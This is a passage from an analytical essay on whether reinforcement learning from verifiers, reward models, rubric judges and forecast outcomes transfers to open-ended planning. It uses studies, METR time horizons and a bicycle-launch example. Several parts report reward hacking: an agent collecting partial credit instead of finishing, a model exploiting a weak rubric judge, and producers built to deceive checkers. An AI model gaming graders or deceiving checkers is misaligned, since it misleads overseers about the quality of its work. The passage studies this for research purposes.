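| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward hardly affects the mathematics scores, but both matter for conversation. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model adds only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, since these responses contain little to rate besides the answer. With Web prompts, the same change adds 12.7 points, and switching from Web to chat prompts adds another 13.4. General-Reasoner, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many Web prompts, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

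A simple ratio expresses how far training in one area substitutes for training in another:

$$T=\frac{\text{gain from training elsewhere}}{\text{gain from training on the task's own kind of data}}$$

On AlpacaEval, mathematics with a verifier gained 25.6 points and chat with a reward model gained 56.9, so *T* is 45 percent. Yin and colleagues' results for three starting models give these ratios:

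| Starting model | Mathematics for conversation, AlpacaEval | Mathematics for conversation, Arena-Hard | Chat for mathematics, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% (25.6 of 56.9 points) | 71% (37.7 of 52.9) | 93% (7.6 of 8.2) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% (21.4 of 49.4) | 59% (23.4 of 39.5) | 90% (12.6 of 14.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% (2.5 of 14.3) | 6% (1.2 of 19.9) | 113% (3.6 of 3.2) |

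Chat training improves mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training does. In the Qwen models, mathematics training improves chat about half as much as chat training does, and in the Llama model it improves chat very little.

The Llama model's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models were raw. A raw model often fails to end its response. On Arena-Hard, the raw 4B model reached the limit of 4,096 tokens in a quarter of its responses, compared with 3 percent after mathematics training. Any training that rewards a finished answer would teach a model to stop, and a judge will prefer a response that ends properly to one that rambles on. That probably accounts for part of the high ratios in the Qwen models. The Llama model could already finish a response, so its 6 and 17 percent may be closer to the real contribution of mathematical reasoning to conversation.

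The programming scores support the same conclusion. During mathematics training, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 58.5 percent to 7.3 percent after the first pass through the training problems, then rose to 81.1 percent by the fifth pass and 82.9 percent after training. Programming ability doesn't disappear and return like that, and Yin and colleagues say the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each run learned the response format. They checked the mathematics results for this problem and found that the gains on MATH500 came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors.

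These figures also provide a rough check on the sceptic's guess that spillover to tasks without a verifier was below 10 percent. Mathematics training closed 29 percent of the 4B model's gap on MATH500 and 27 percent of its gap on AlpacaEval. The ratio of the two gives a spillover of about 93 percent. For the Llama model, the same calculation gives 56 percent on AlpacaEval and 29 percent on Arena-Hard, but these figures are uncertain because the model gained only 16 questions out of 500 on MATH500. The guess still looks too low for conversation, though it was about unverified tasks in general, many of which are less like mathematics than conversation is.

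Yin and colleagues checked for some obvious errors. A second judge, Google's Gemini, gave lower scores but still put the chat-trained model well ahead, and smaller reward models gave similar results. Only one configuration had a repeat run, which differed by up to 2.1 points on most tests and by 4 on one, so small differences in the tables mean little. The runs were also tiny, with about 61,000 attempts each, compared with 5.3 million in DeepSeek's main experiment. The models answered in a single turn, without the long chains of thought that distinguish reasoning models. A laboratory's much longer run could build skills that these runs were too short to develop.

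The order of training mattered. Training on mathematics and then chat produced the best mathematics score of any 4B run, 83.2 on MATH500, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. Training on chat first and mathematics second lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. So later training on verifiable problems can undo part of what a model learned from broader feedback.

### New ability or greater reliability

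Chat training surprisingly produced a gain 93 percent as large as mathematics training did, even though only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics and the reward model had no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may be able to recognize correct reasoning without one. Another possibility is that neither kind of training taught the model much mathematics, and both made it more consistent in using what it had already learned. Morris and colleagues' success with 13 adjustable numbers also fits this explanation.

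Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves the problem within *k* attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 81 percent of the time. If RL raises the 5 percent to 50, the model becomes far more reliable, but it could already solve the problem. To show that RL has added a new ability, the trained model would have to produce solutions that the starting model doesn't find even with a very large number of attempts.

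RL can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and training raises the first to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 10 to 45 percent. But pass@32, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, falls from an average of 97 percent to 50 percent, because the model no longer uses the approach that sometimes solved the second problem.

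Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with RLVR beat their starting models on one attempt, but as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning paths it already has, without adding new ones. They found that imitating a stronger model can add new paths.

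One reply is that pass@k gives too much credit for luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem about 3 percent of the time within 32 attempts and about 64 percent of the time within 1,024. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On that measure, the trained models stayed ahead as *k* grew. But Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

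Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts they allowed. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that training on GURU raised pass@k most on complex tasks that are rare in pretraining text. If both findings hold up, RL can add ability where the starting model has little, but this may require long training on that kind of task.

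Yin and colleagues' data do not fully support either side. They pooled 90 problems from the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 and sampled 32 attempts at each.

| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 7.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 14.3% | 28.4% | 38.9% |
| Web, verifier | 12.1% | 29.4% | 42.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7% | 26.9% | 36.7% |

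The trained models stay ahead through 32 attempts, but by then the mathematics model leads by only five problems out of 90. On the 2026 exam alone, the starting model solved 11 of 30 problems within 32 attempts and the mathematics model solved 9. Alibaba released Qwen3 before that exam took place, so the exam's problems cannot have been in the model's pretraining data. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, and 32 attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim about hundreds of attempts.

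Greater reliability would be valuable for open-world planning even if RL added no new ability. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try 1,000 times and keep the one proof that passes. The bicycle company will launch in Brazil once and has no checker to pick the best of 1,000 plans, so only success on the first attempt counts, and that is what RL improves most clearly. But whether RL adds new ability still matters for how good the plans can become. If Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR could make a model produce the best plans in its existing repertoire more often, but a better plan would have to come from something other than RLVR.

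### Agents trained on office work

None of these experiments trained a model to act. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters in the controlled runs, and mostly answered one question at a time. A good conversational reply also differs greatly from a good plan. For example, a judge can like a recommendation of hotels in Hong Kong without anyone checking whether rooms were available.

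In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks closer to the work that developers want to automate. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, was much larger, with 122 billion parameters, of which it uses about 10 billion for each token. The training set had 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsers, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program scored each attempt by the share of the criteria that the finished files met.

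The starting model almost never completed a task, so there were too few successes for RL to reinforce. Mehta and colleagues therefore first had it imitate 3,000 good attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They also gave partial credit during RL, including some for making an effort. In a trial with four attempts per task, the model completed 17 percent of tasks at least once but earned some reward on 83 percent. Under an earlier version of the reward, the model learned to collect credit for partly finished attempts instead of finishing.

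| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (varied tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (serving simulated customers) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

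The two software results are the most interesting because the training set contained no software engineering. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about a third as large as the gain on the office tasks kept out of training, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was about a sixth as large. This comparison is crude because the tests differ in difficulty and the 17.5-point gain on the office tasks represents just seven tasks.

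Mehta and colleagues also compared how the model worked before and after training. On 731 pairs of attempts at the same software problems, the share in which the model ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent after training, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. They describe similar changes in office work. On a task about online shopping, the untrained model calculated conversion rates by dividing clicks by store views and reported rates above 100 percent. The trained model worked out the order of the events and divided store views by clicks. While scheduling courses, the untrained model noted a rule about which courses it could choose, broke the rule while fixing a different problem, and then declared the schedule correct. The trained model was better at keeping track of the original requirement while making repairs.

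These are the habits optimists expect to carry over to a market launch. The model was not explicitly rewarded for checking its work or sticking to the original requirement, so it must have picked up these habits some other way. It may have copied them from Kimi K2.6. Mehta and colleagues can't separate the effects of imitation and RL, because they tested only the model that had been through both stages. They also did a single training run and chose their examples of changed behaviour mainly from tasks that the untrained model had failed and the trained model had passed. The rise in testing is stronger evidence, since it covers all 731 pairs.

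The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which had also inspired the training tasks and shared some of their tools, so familiarity with the tools probably helped. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found that differences in interface limit how well agents trained by RL do in unfamiliar environments. A model can choose the right next step and still send the request in a form that the new program rejects. Tests could then understate how much skill has transferred, and a modest amount of practice with the new tools might reveal it.

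Good results inside a single environment can overstate transfer. *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), a study of simulated customer support, reports that one pass of RL raised a model's success on tasks kept out of training from 25 to 37 percent. But those tasks came from the same simulated company. Mehta and colleagues argue in the later study that a model can do well on such tasks by learning the quirks of the tools and the scoring, so they went on to use outside tests.

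A second and third pass over the same office tasks made the model worse, and Mehta and colleagues suspect that new kinds of tasks would help more than repetition. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study of RL for agents, found that agents did better in unfamiliar settings when their training environments had a lot of information to sort through and required long plans that depended on earlier results. Running a business involves both, so environments that resemble real work may transfer better than simple puzzles. The finding is a correlation across only four training environments, including an imitation online shop and a box-pushing puzzle. All four can restart after a failure, and so can the five outside tests that Mehta and colleagues used. Even in τ²-Bench, the only one of the five built around another party with its own wishes, a researcher can bring back the same customer after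 the agent has given bad advice.

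## Substitutes for exact verifiers

Step 2 of the argument that verifiers limit danger is that signals practical to train on exist only for short, self-contained tasks. Reward models were already a partial exception, since they can score replies that no program could check. Since 2025, researchers have gone well beyond ordinary RLHF by rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer more probable, combining reward models with long chains of thought, having judges grade responses against rubrics, or waiting for real-world outcomes.

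### The probability of a known answer

Many questions have a known answer that a program can't reliably recognize. If the key has "sodium chloride" and the model writes "table salt", a program that compares text marks a correct answer wrong. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoid the comparison in *RLPR*. Once the model has written its reasoning and an answer, they replace its answer with the one from the key and measure how probable the model finds each token of it. The reward is

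$$\hat r=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-r_0,\;0,\;1\Big)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the reference answer, *p*<sub>i</sub> the probability of token *i* after the reasoning, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the average probability when the model sees only the question. The clip sets negative values to zero. If the average is 0.5 without the reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.3. Subtracting *r*<sub>0</sub> keeps the model from earning credit for answers that are easy to guess.

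Averaging the token probabilities is less sensitive to a single unlikely token than multiplying them. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues based the reward on the product instead of the average, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 percent.

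They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a raw model, on 77,000 questions from many subjects other than mathematics. Its average on four tests of general reasoning rose from 44.9 to 56.1 percent. Training on the same questions with a program that compares answers reached 54.7 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new reward. That is surprising, because the program is unreliable on such questions. In a small check against human marking, it ranked correct responses above incorrect ones only about 61 percent of the time, counting ties as half, against 50 percent by chance. The new reward made more difference to a Llama model, which reached 48.5 percent with it and 44.4 percent with the program.

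Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to answers as long as a mathematical proof in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. Their method, JEPO, treats the chain of thought *c* as a hidden step between the question *x* and the reference answer *a*\*. Ideally, training would raise the total probability of reaching *a*\* through any chain of thought. The logarithm of that total is hard to optimize from a few samples, so JEPO raises a quantity that can never exceed it:

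$$\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big]$$

Suppose half of the model's chains of thought make the reference answer 90 percent likely and the other half make it 10 percent likely. The answer's overall probability is 50 percent, but the lower bound corresponds to 30 percent. Averaging over two chains before taking the logarithm raises this to 39 percent, and averaging over more chains brings it closer to 50 percent. Each update makes helpful chains of thought more probable and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer after each chain.

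On unseen competition mathematics problems, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a verifier. It had an advantage on a dataset of about 22,000 problems because it could learn from all of them, including the 40 percent or more that the automatic scorer couldn't mark. On a dataset containing only proofs, JEPO made the reference proofs more probable than imitation training did.

However, Tang and colleagues never checked whether the model's own proofs were correct, since even leading models struggle to mark them. A higher probability for the reference proof is weak evidence that the model's own proofs are correct. In the experiment with partly markable answers, ordinary reinforcement learning improved accuracy without making the reference answers more probable. The direct update on the reference answer also encourages a model to memorize that answer regardless of its reasoning,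 and the proof results depended heavily on this update.

Both methods still need a reference answer, though not a verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) also needs one, because it derives a graded reward from how consistent a model's answers are with the reference. The bicycle company has no reference plan for entering Brazil. If it used a competitor's successful plan as the reference, training would reward the model for making that plan more probable, even if a different plan would suit the company better.

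### Reward models and long reasoning

Ordinary RLHF uses a reward model, which needs no reference answer, but it trains a model to reply without thinking at length first. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) introduces RLMT, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before its response and a reward model scores only the response. Training therefore favours any reasoning that leads to a response people would probably like.

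Bhaskar and colleagues first trained small models to imitate examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini, then trained them on about 7,500 real user requests. They trained a second copy of each model in the same way but without the reasoning. The table shows the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

| Test | Starting model | Twin without reasoning | RLMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat, from −100 to 100) | −7.0 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
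| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 32.1 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 5.1 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 36.4 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 23.8 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

Reasoning clearly helped with chat, which has no verifier. RLMT models scored 10 to 25 points higher on chat and creative writing than models that had learned to reason from mathematics, so training on the open-ended task worked much better than transfer.

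The lower half of the table shows the weakness of this signal. The Llama model got much better at writing replies that judges prefer, but slightly worse at recalling facts and following exact instructions. A Qwen model's IFBench score fell from 28.2 to 20.1, though most of that drop came from the imitation stage. The reward model evidently did little to protect abilities that don't affect how much people like a reply. It may still detect some kinds of correctness, since Yin and colleagues found that training on chat with a reward model also improved performance in mathematics.

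### Judges with rubrics

A reward model gives one overall score, and nobody can easily tell what it reflects. A rubric divides the judgment into criteria written for the particular question, such as whether a medical answer mentions the symptoms that need urgent care. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,g_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

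Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), of Scale AI, introduced this form of training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Compared with a judge that simply rates each response on a scale, their best version produced relative improvements of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7 percent on graduate-level science questions.

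In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relayed a report that OpenAI was using a more general substitute, a "universal verifier" that rated responses automatically, even in creative writing. OpenAI had reportedly also used it for the model that reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Secondhand accounts describe a language model that researches another model's answers and then grades them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a technical description, so outsiders can't tell whether the universal verifier was more than a language-model judge with good tools. Published work on rubrics is the best available guide to what such a judge can do.

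*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training a planner this way. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. The model being trained was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan against the criteria and checked it for general faults such as vague steps or wasted effort.

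Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70 percent of the goals. They also approved 84 percent of the criteria. Training on one field improved plans in others. But nobody carried out the plans, because running the experiments would have been too slow and expensive. In early runs the plans grew much longer, since longer plans are likely to meet more criteria and judges tend to favour length, so Goel and colleagues had to impose a strict length limit.

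Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, studied this kind of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies regraded the responses against the same rubrics.

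With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the criteria the weak judge had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65 percent. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The weak judge often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or implied something it should have stated.

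The stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

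Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the weighting of the rubrics explains this. About 90 percent of the weight went to things a response should include, and only about 9 percent to whether its claims were true or to leaving out what didn't belong. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing the facts it should contain. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. Their reference judges were also language models, though these agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

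*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes training with several judges and making their disagreement part of the reward. This should help when one judge has a weakness that the others don't. It would help less with errors that judges share, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. A panel also can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

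### Grading a market plan

Suppose the bicycle company trains a model to write plans for entering Brazil and has a judge grade them against a rubric. The judge has the plan, the company's instructions and a search engine.

| The judge can assess | The judge cannot assess |
|---|---|
| Whether the budget adds up and the steps fit together | Whether customers will pay the proposed price |
| Whether the plan omits something, such as battery certification | Whether rivals will cut their prices in response |
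| Whether the stated import duty is correct | Whether the distributor will keep its promises |
| Whether the plan respects the owners' limits on spending | How the choice of distributor will affect the brand in five years |
| Whether the plan gives reasons for its assumptions | What the rejected plans would have earned |

Suppose the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. A plan meets nine of them by covering particular topics, including rivals' likely response, and the tenth by avoiding unsupported claims. A cautious plan proposes a trial in one city to find out how rivals react. It covers six of the nine topics and makes no unsupported claims, so it scores 0.7. A more polished plan covers all nine topics and confidently predicts that rivals will hold their prices for a year. Even if the judge notices that nothing supports this prediction, the plan loses only 0.1 and scores 0.9.

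Suppose eight of the model's 16 attempts resemble the polished plan and eight resemble the cautious one. DeepSeek's algorithm gives each polished plan a weight of +1 and each cautious plan a weight of −1, so the next batch will contain more confident predictions and fewer trials. If rivals do cut their prices, the company will lose $2 million on the polished plan, when a trial would have lost only $200,000. That difference doesn't affect the model's reward, because the judge set it after reading the plan, before the company carried it out.

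The company could add a criterion that rewards trials, but the model would then learn to include one in every plan, even when the delay would let a rival sign the only good distributor. Deciding when a trial is worthwhile depends on the right-hand column of the table. A better judge would make fewer mistakes in the left-hand column, which is useful because many real plans fail because of omissions and bad arithmetic. But once few of these faults remain, further training mostly rewards whatever else makes a plan look good to the judge.

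### Learning from events

The world itself can supply the missing marks if the developer asks about events that have already happened. Researchers have trained models on such questions since at least *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). The model gives a probability *p* that an event will happen, and the developer scores it by the Brier score,

$$(p-o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that really has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 100 percent has an expected score of 0.30. A forecaster therefore does best on average by reporting its honest estimate.

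*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment built from more than 2,100 resolved questions on Polymarket, a betting site. The model searches the web, reads pages and looks up financial data before it makes a forecast, so training also rewards good research. After one pass through the questions, the model, which uses about three billion parameters per token, scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 265 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. The more impressive result is that the small model matched Claude at about 5 percent of the cost.

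This kind of training fails if the model can find out what happened. A search for a past election will usually return the result, and a page first published before the election may have been updated since. Afifi and colleagues give every question a cutoff date and apply several layers of filtering so that searches, pages and price data contain only information published before it. The model may also have read about the outcome in pretraining, so a developer needs events that took place after the pretraining data ends.

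*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The system stores the model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes, then calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds, but each round of training has to wait until the outcomes are known. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more from each outcome by using it to score forecasts made on several earlier dates.

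*AlphaBet* also notes that dividing by the spread of scores in the group, a step in DeepSeek's algorithm, can undermine honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and the model's forecasts cluster around 70 percent. Without the division, a "yes" outcome pushes the forecasts up with a strength of 0.3, and a "no" pushes them down with a strength of 0.7. Since "yes" happens seven times in ten, the pushes balance. The division makes them about equally strong, so the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones by seven to three, and the forecasts drift toward certainty. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division.

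A more basic limit is that these questions concern events the forecaster doesn't influence. The decision formula given earlier requires the probability of each outcome *if the planner takes a particular action*. The company could train a model on whether Brazil raised its import duty or a rival cut prices last year, but it couldn't find out how that rival would have reacted to a launch that never took place. Records of other companies' launches would help, as Christiano suggested with his 10,000 historical plans. But companies hire distributors for reasons that also affect their success, so a model could learn that using a distributor is correlated with profit without learning whether hiring one would raise it.

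### Whether checking is easier than producing

Judges and rubrics are useful only if checking work is easier than producing it. Wei's examples showed that this depends on the task, and alignment researchers disagree about how often it will be true of AI's work.

In mathematics, checking work is sometimes clearly harder than producing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the result will struggle to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, yet no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Optimists reply that a checker doesn't have to accept all valid work. They say the checker can require the two primes along with the product, send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a taller pile of sand when it's hard to tell whether the pile reaches the requested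 six inches.

This reply is weaker when the producer wants to deceive the checker. An adversary will look for a program that seems certain to stop but runs forever, which an honest programmer has no reason to write. The checker has to be right about every submission, including those designed to exploit its blind spots. Many websites avoid this problem by forbidding users to post raw web code, because restricting what people can write is easier than checking that it is harmless.

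Optimists propose using a second AI as a critic. For example, proving that a program has no security holes is very hard, but confirming a hole that someone has pointed out is usually easy. Sceptics object that fixing one hole after another never shows that none remain. They also doubt that people can always recognize a valid criticism, and point to juries, which hear lawyers criticize each other's arguments and still reach unreliable verdicts. But juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as bias or inattention.

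Reinforcement learning creates some of this pressure even without any intent to deceive. Training reinforces whatever the judge passes, including responses it passes by mistake, so those responses become more common. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 83 percent of medical criteria before training began, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was wrong by the panel's standard.

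The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* attributes much of the apparent ease of checking to extra information, such as the answer key in Wei's competition problem. Goel and colleagues' grader was no more capable than the model it graded, but it had criteria taken from a finished paper. The post also points out that producing is in one sense simpler than checking, because a producer needs only one good solution to each problem, while a perfect checker has to classify every possible solution. Someone with a perfect checker could find solutions by trying candidates until one passed, but someone who can produce one good solution may be unable to recognize another.

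The extra information that would help the judge grade the market plan is what customers and rivals will do, which nobody knows yet. A critic can point out that the plan depends on rivals holding their prices, but the judge can't look up whether they will.

### Which open-world tasks have become trainable

Step 2 is false as written. Developers can now train models on open-ended conversation, medical advice, research plans and forecasts of political events, none of which has an exact verifier when the model responds. Length does not always prevent training either, as Mehta and colleagues showed with office tasks.

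A narrower version of the step holds. For the Brazilian launch, developers could train a model to answer questions about import rules, write to distributors, draft a complete and consistent plan, and estimate the chance that the government will raise the duty. They can't get a training signal as easily for choosing between a distributor and company-owned shops based on profit three years later, or for predicting how a particular rival would respond to the choice. The choice changes how other people behave, and the company can observe the result only of the option it picks.

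Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would go far beyond trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Forecasting now has a direct training signal, and persuasion has an indirect one because reward models and judges reward responses that people are likely to approve of. A developer who relies on these signals may get a model that is better at winning support for a plan than at choosing one that works.

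## Performance on open-ended real-world tasks

Developers and outside researchers have tested released models in ways the controlled studies did not. They had the models run shops, forecast political events, answer research questions and finish work that an employer needed, then observed the outcomes. These models are far larger and have had far more training than those in the controlled studies. But outsiders don't know what that training contained, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of where the ability came from.

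### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

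$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes.

The success curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80 percent horizon is far shorter than the 50 percent one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures give a β of about 0.8 and a 26 percent chance of finishing an eight-hour task. An employer willing to accept one failure in five could have relied on GPT-5 only for tasks of under half an hour.

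A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only a loose guide to which tasks a model can do.

METR's human times come from professionals who have about five years of relevant experience but start each task without prior context, as a new contractor would. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

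The measurements became very noisy as models reached the end of the suite. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for existing models, even though the models themselves stay the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when the suite was enlarged in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days.

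In November, METR replaced the suite's upper end with tasks that take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

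Almost all of this concerns software. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences METR itself listed in 2025. A program could score every task, no task involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Similar features separate a competition problem from launching an electric bicycle in Brazil. METR also found that success drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of only running the tests.

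The November update includes some messier tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. The designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it for Claude Opus 5.5, though a design can apparently clear that bar without being useful to METR.

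### Work that an employer needed

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on real tasks from its own researchers, rather than tasks chosen because a program could score them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks the agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that would take four to eight hours.

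Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Checkability alone doesn't explain these differences, because serving code can be tested. But that code has to fit a large system that exists only inside OpenAI, and Byrnes's account of project-specific knowledge would predict that agents struggle with it.

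OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, so the credit for those successes is shared between people and agents. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may prefer to do their own planning, and the figures are consistent with both.

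These measurements are limited because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out the sessions it was unsure about. Researchers also choose which jobs to delegate, so the success rate understates progress if they hand over harder jobs as agents improve, and overstates ability if they keep back jobs they expect agents to fail.

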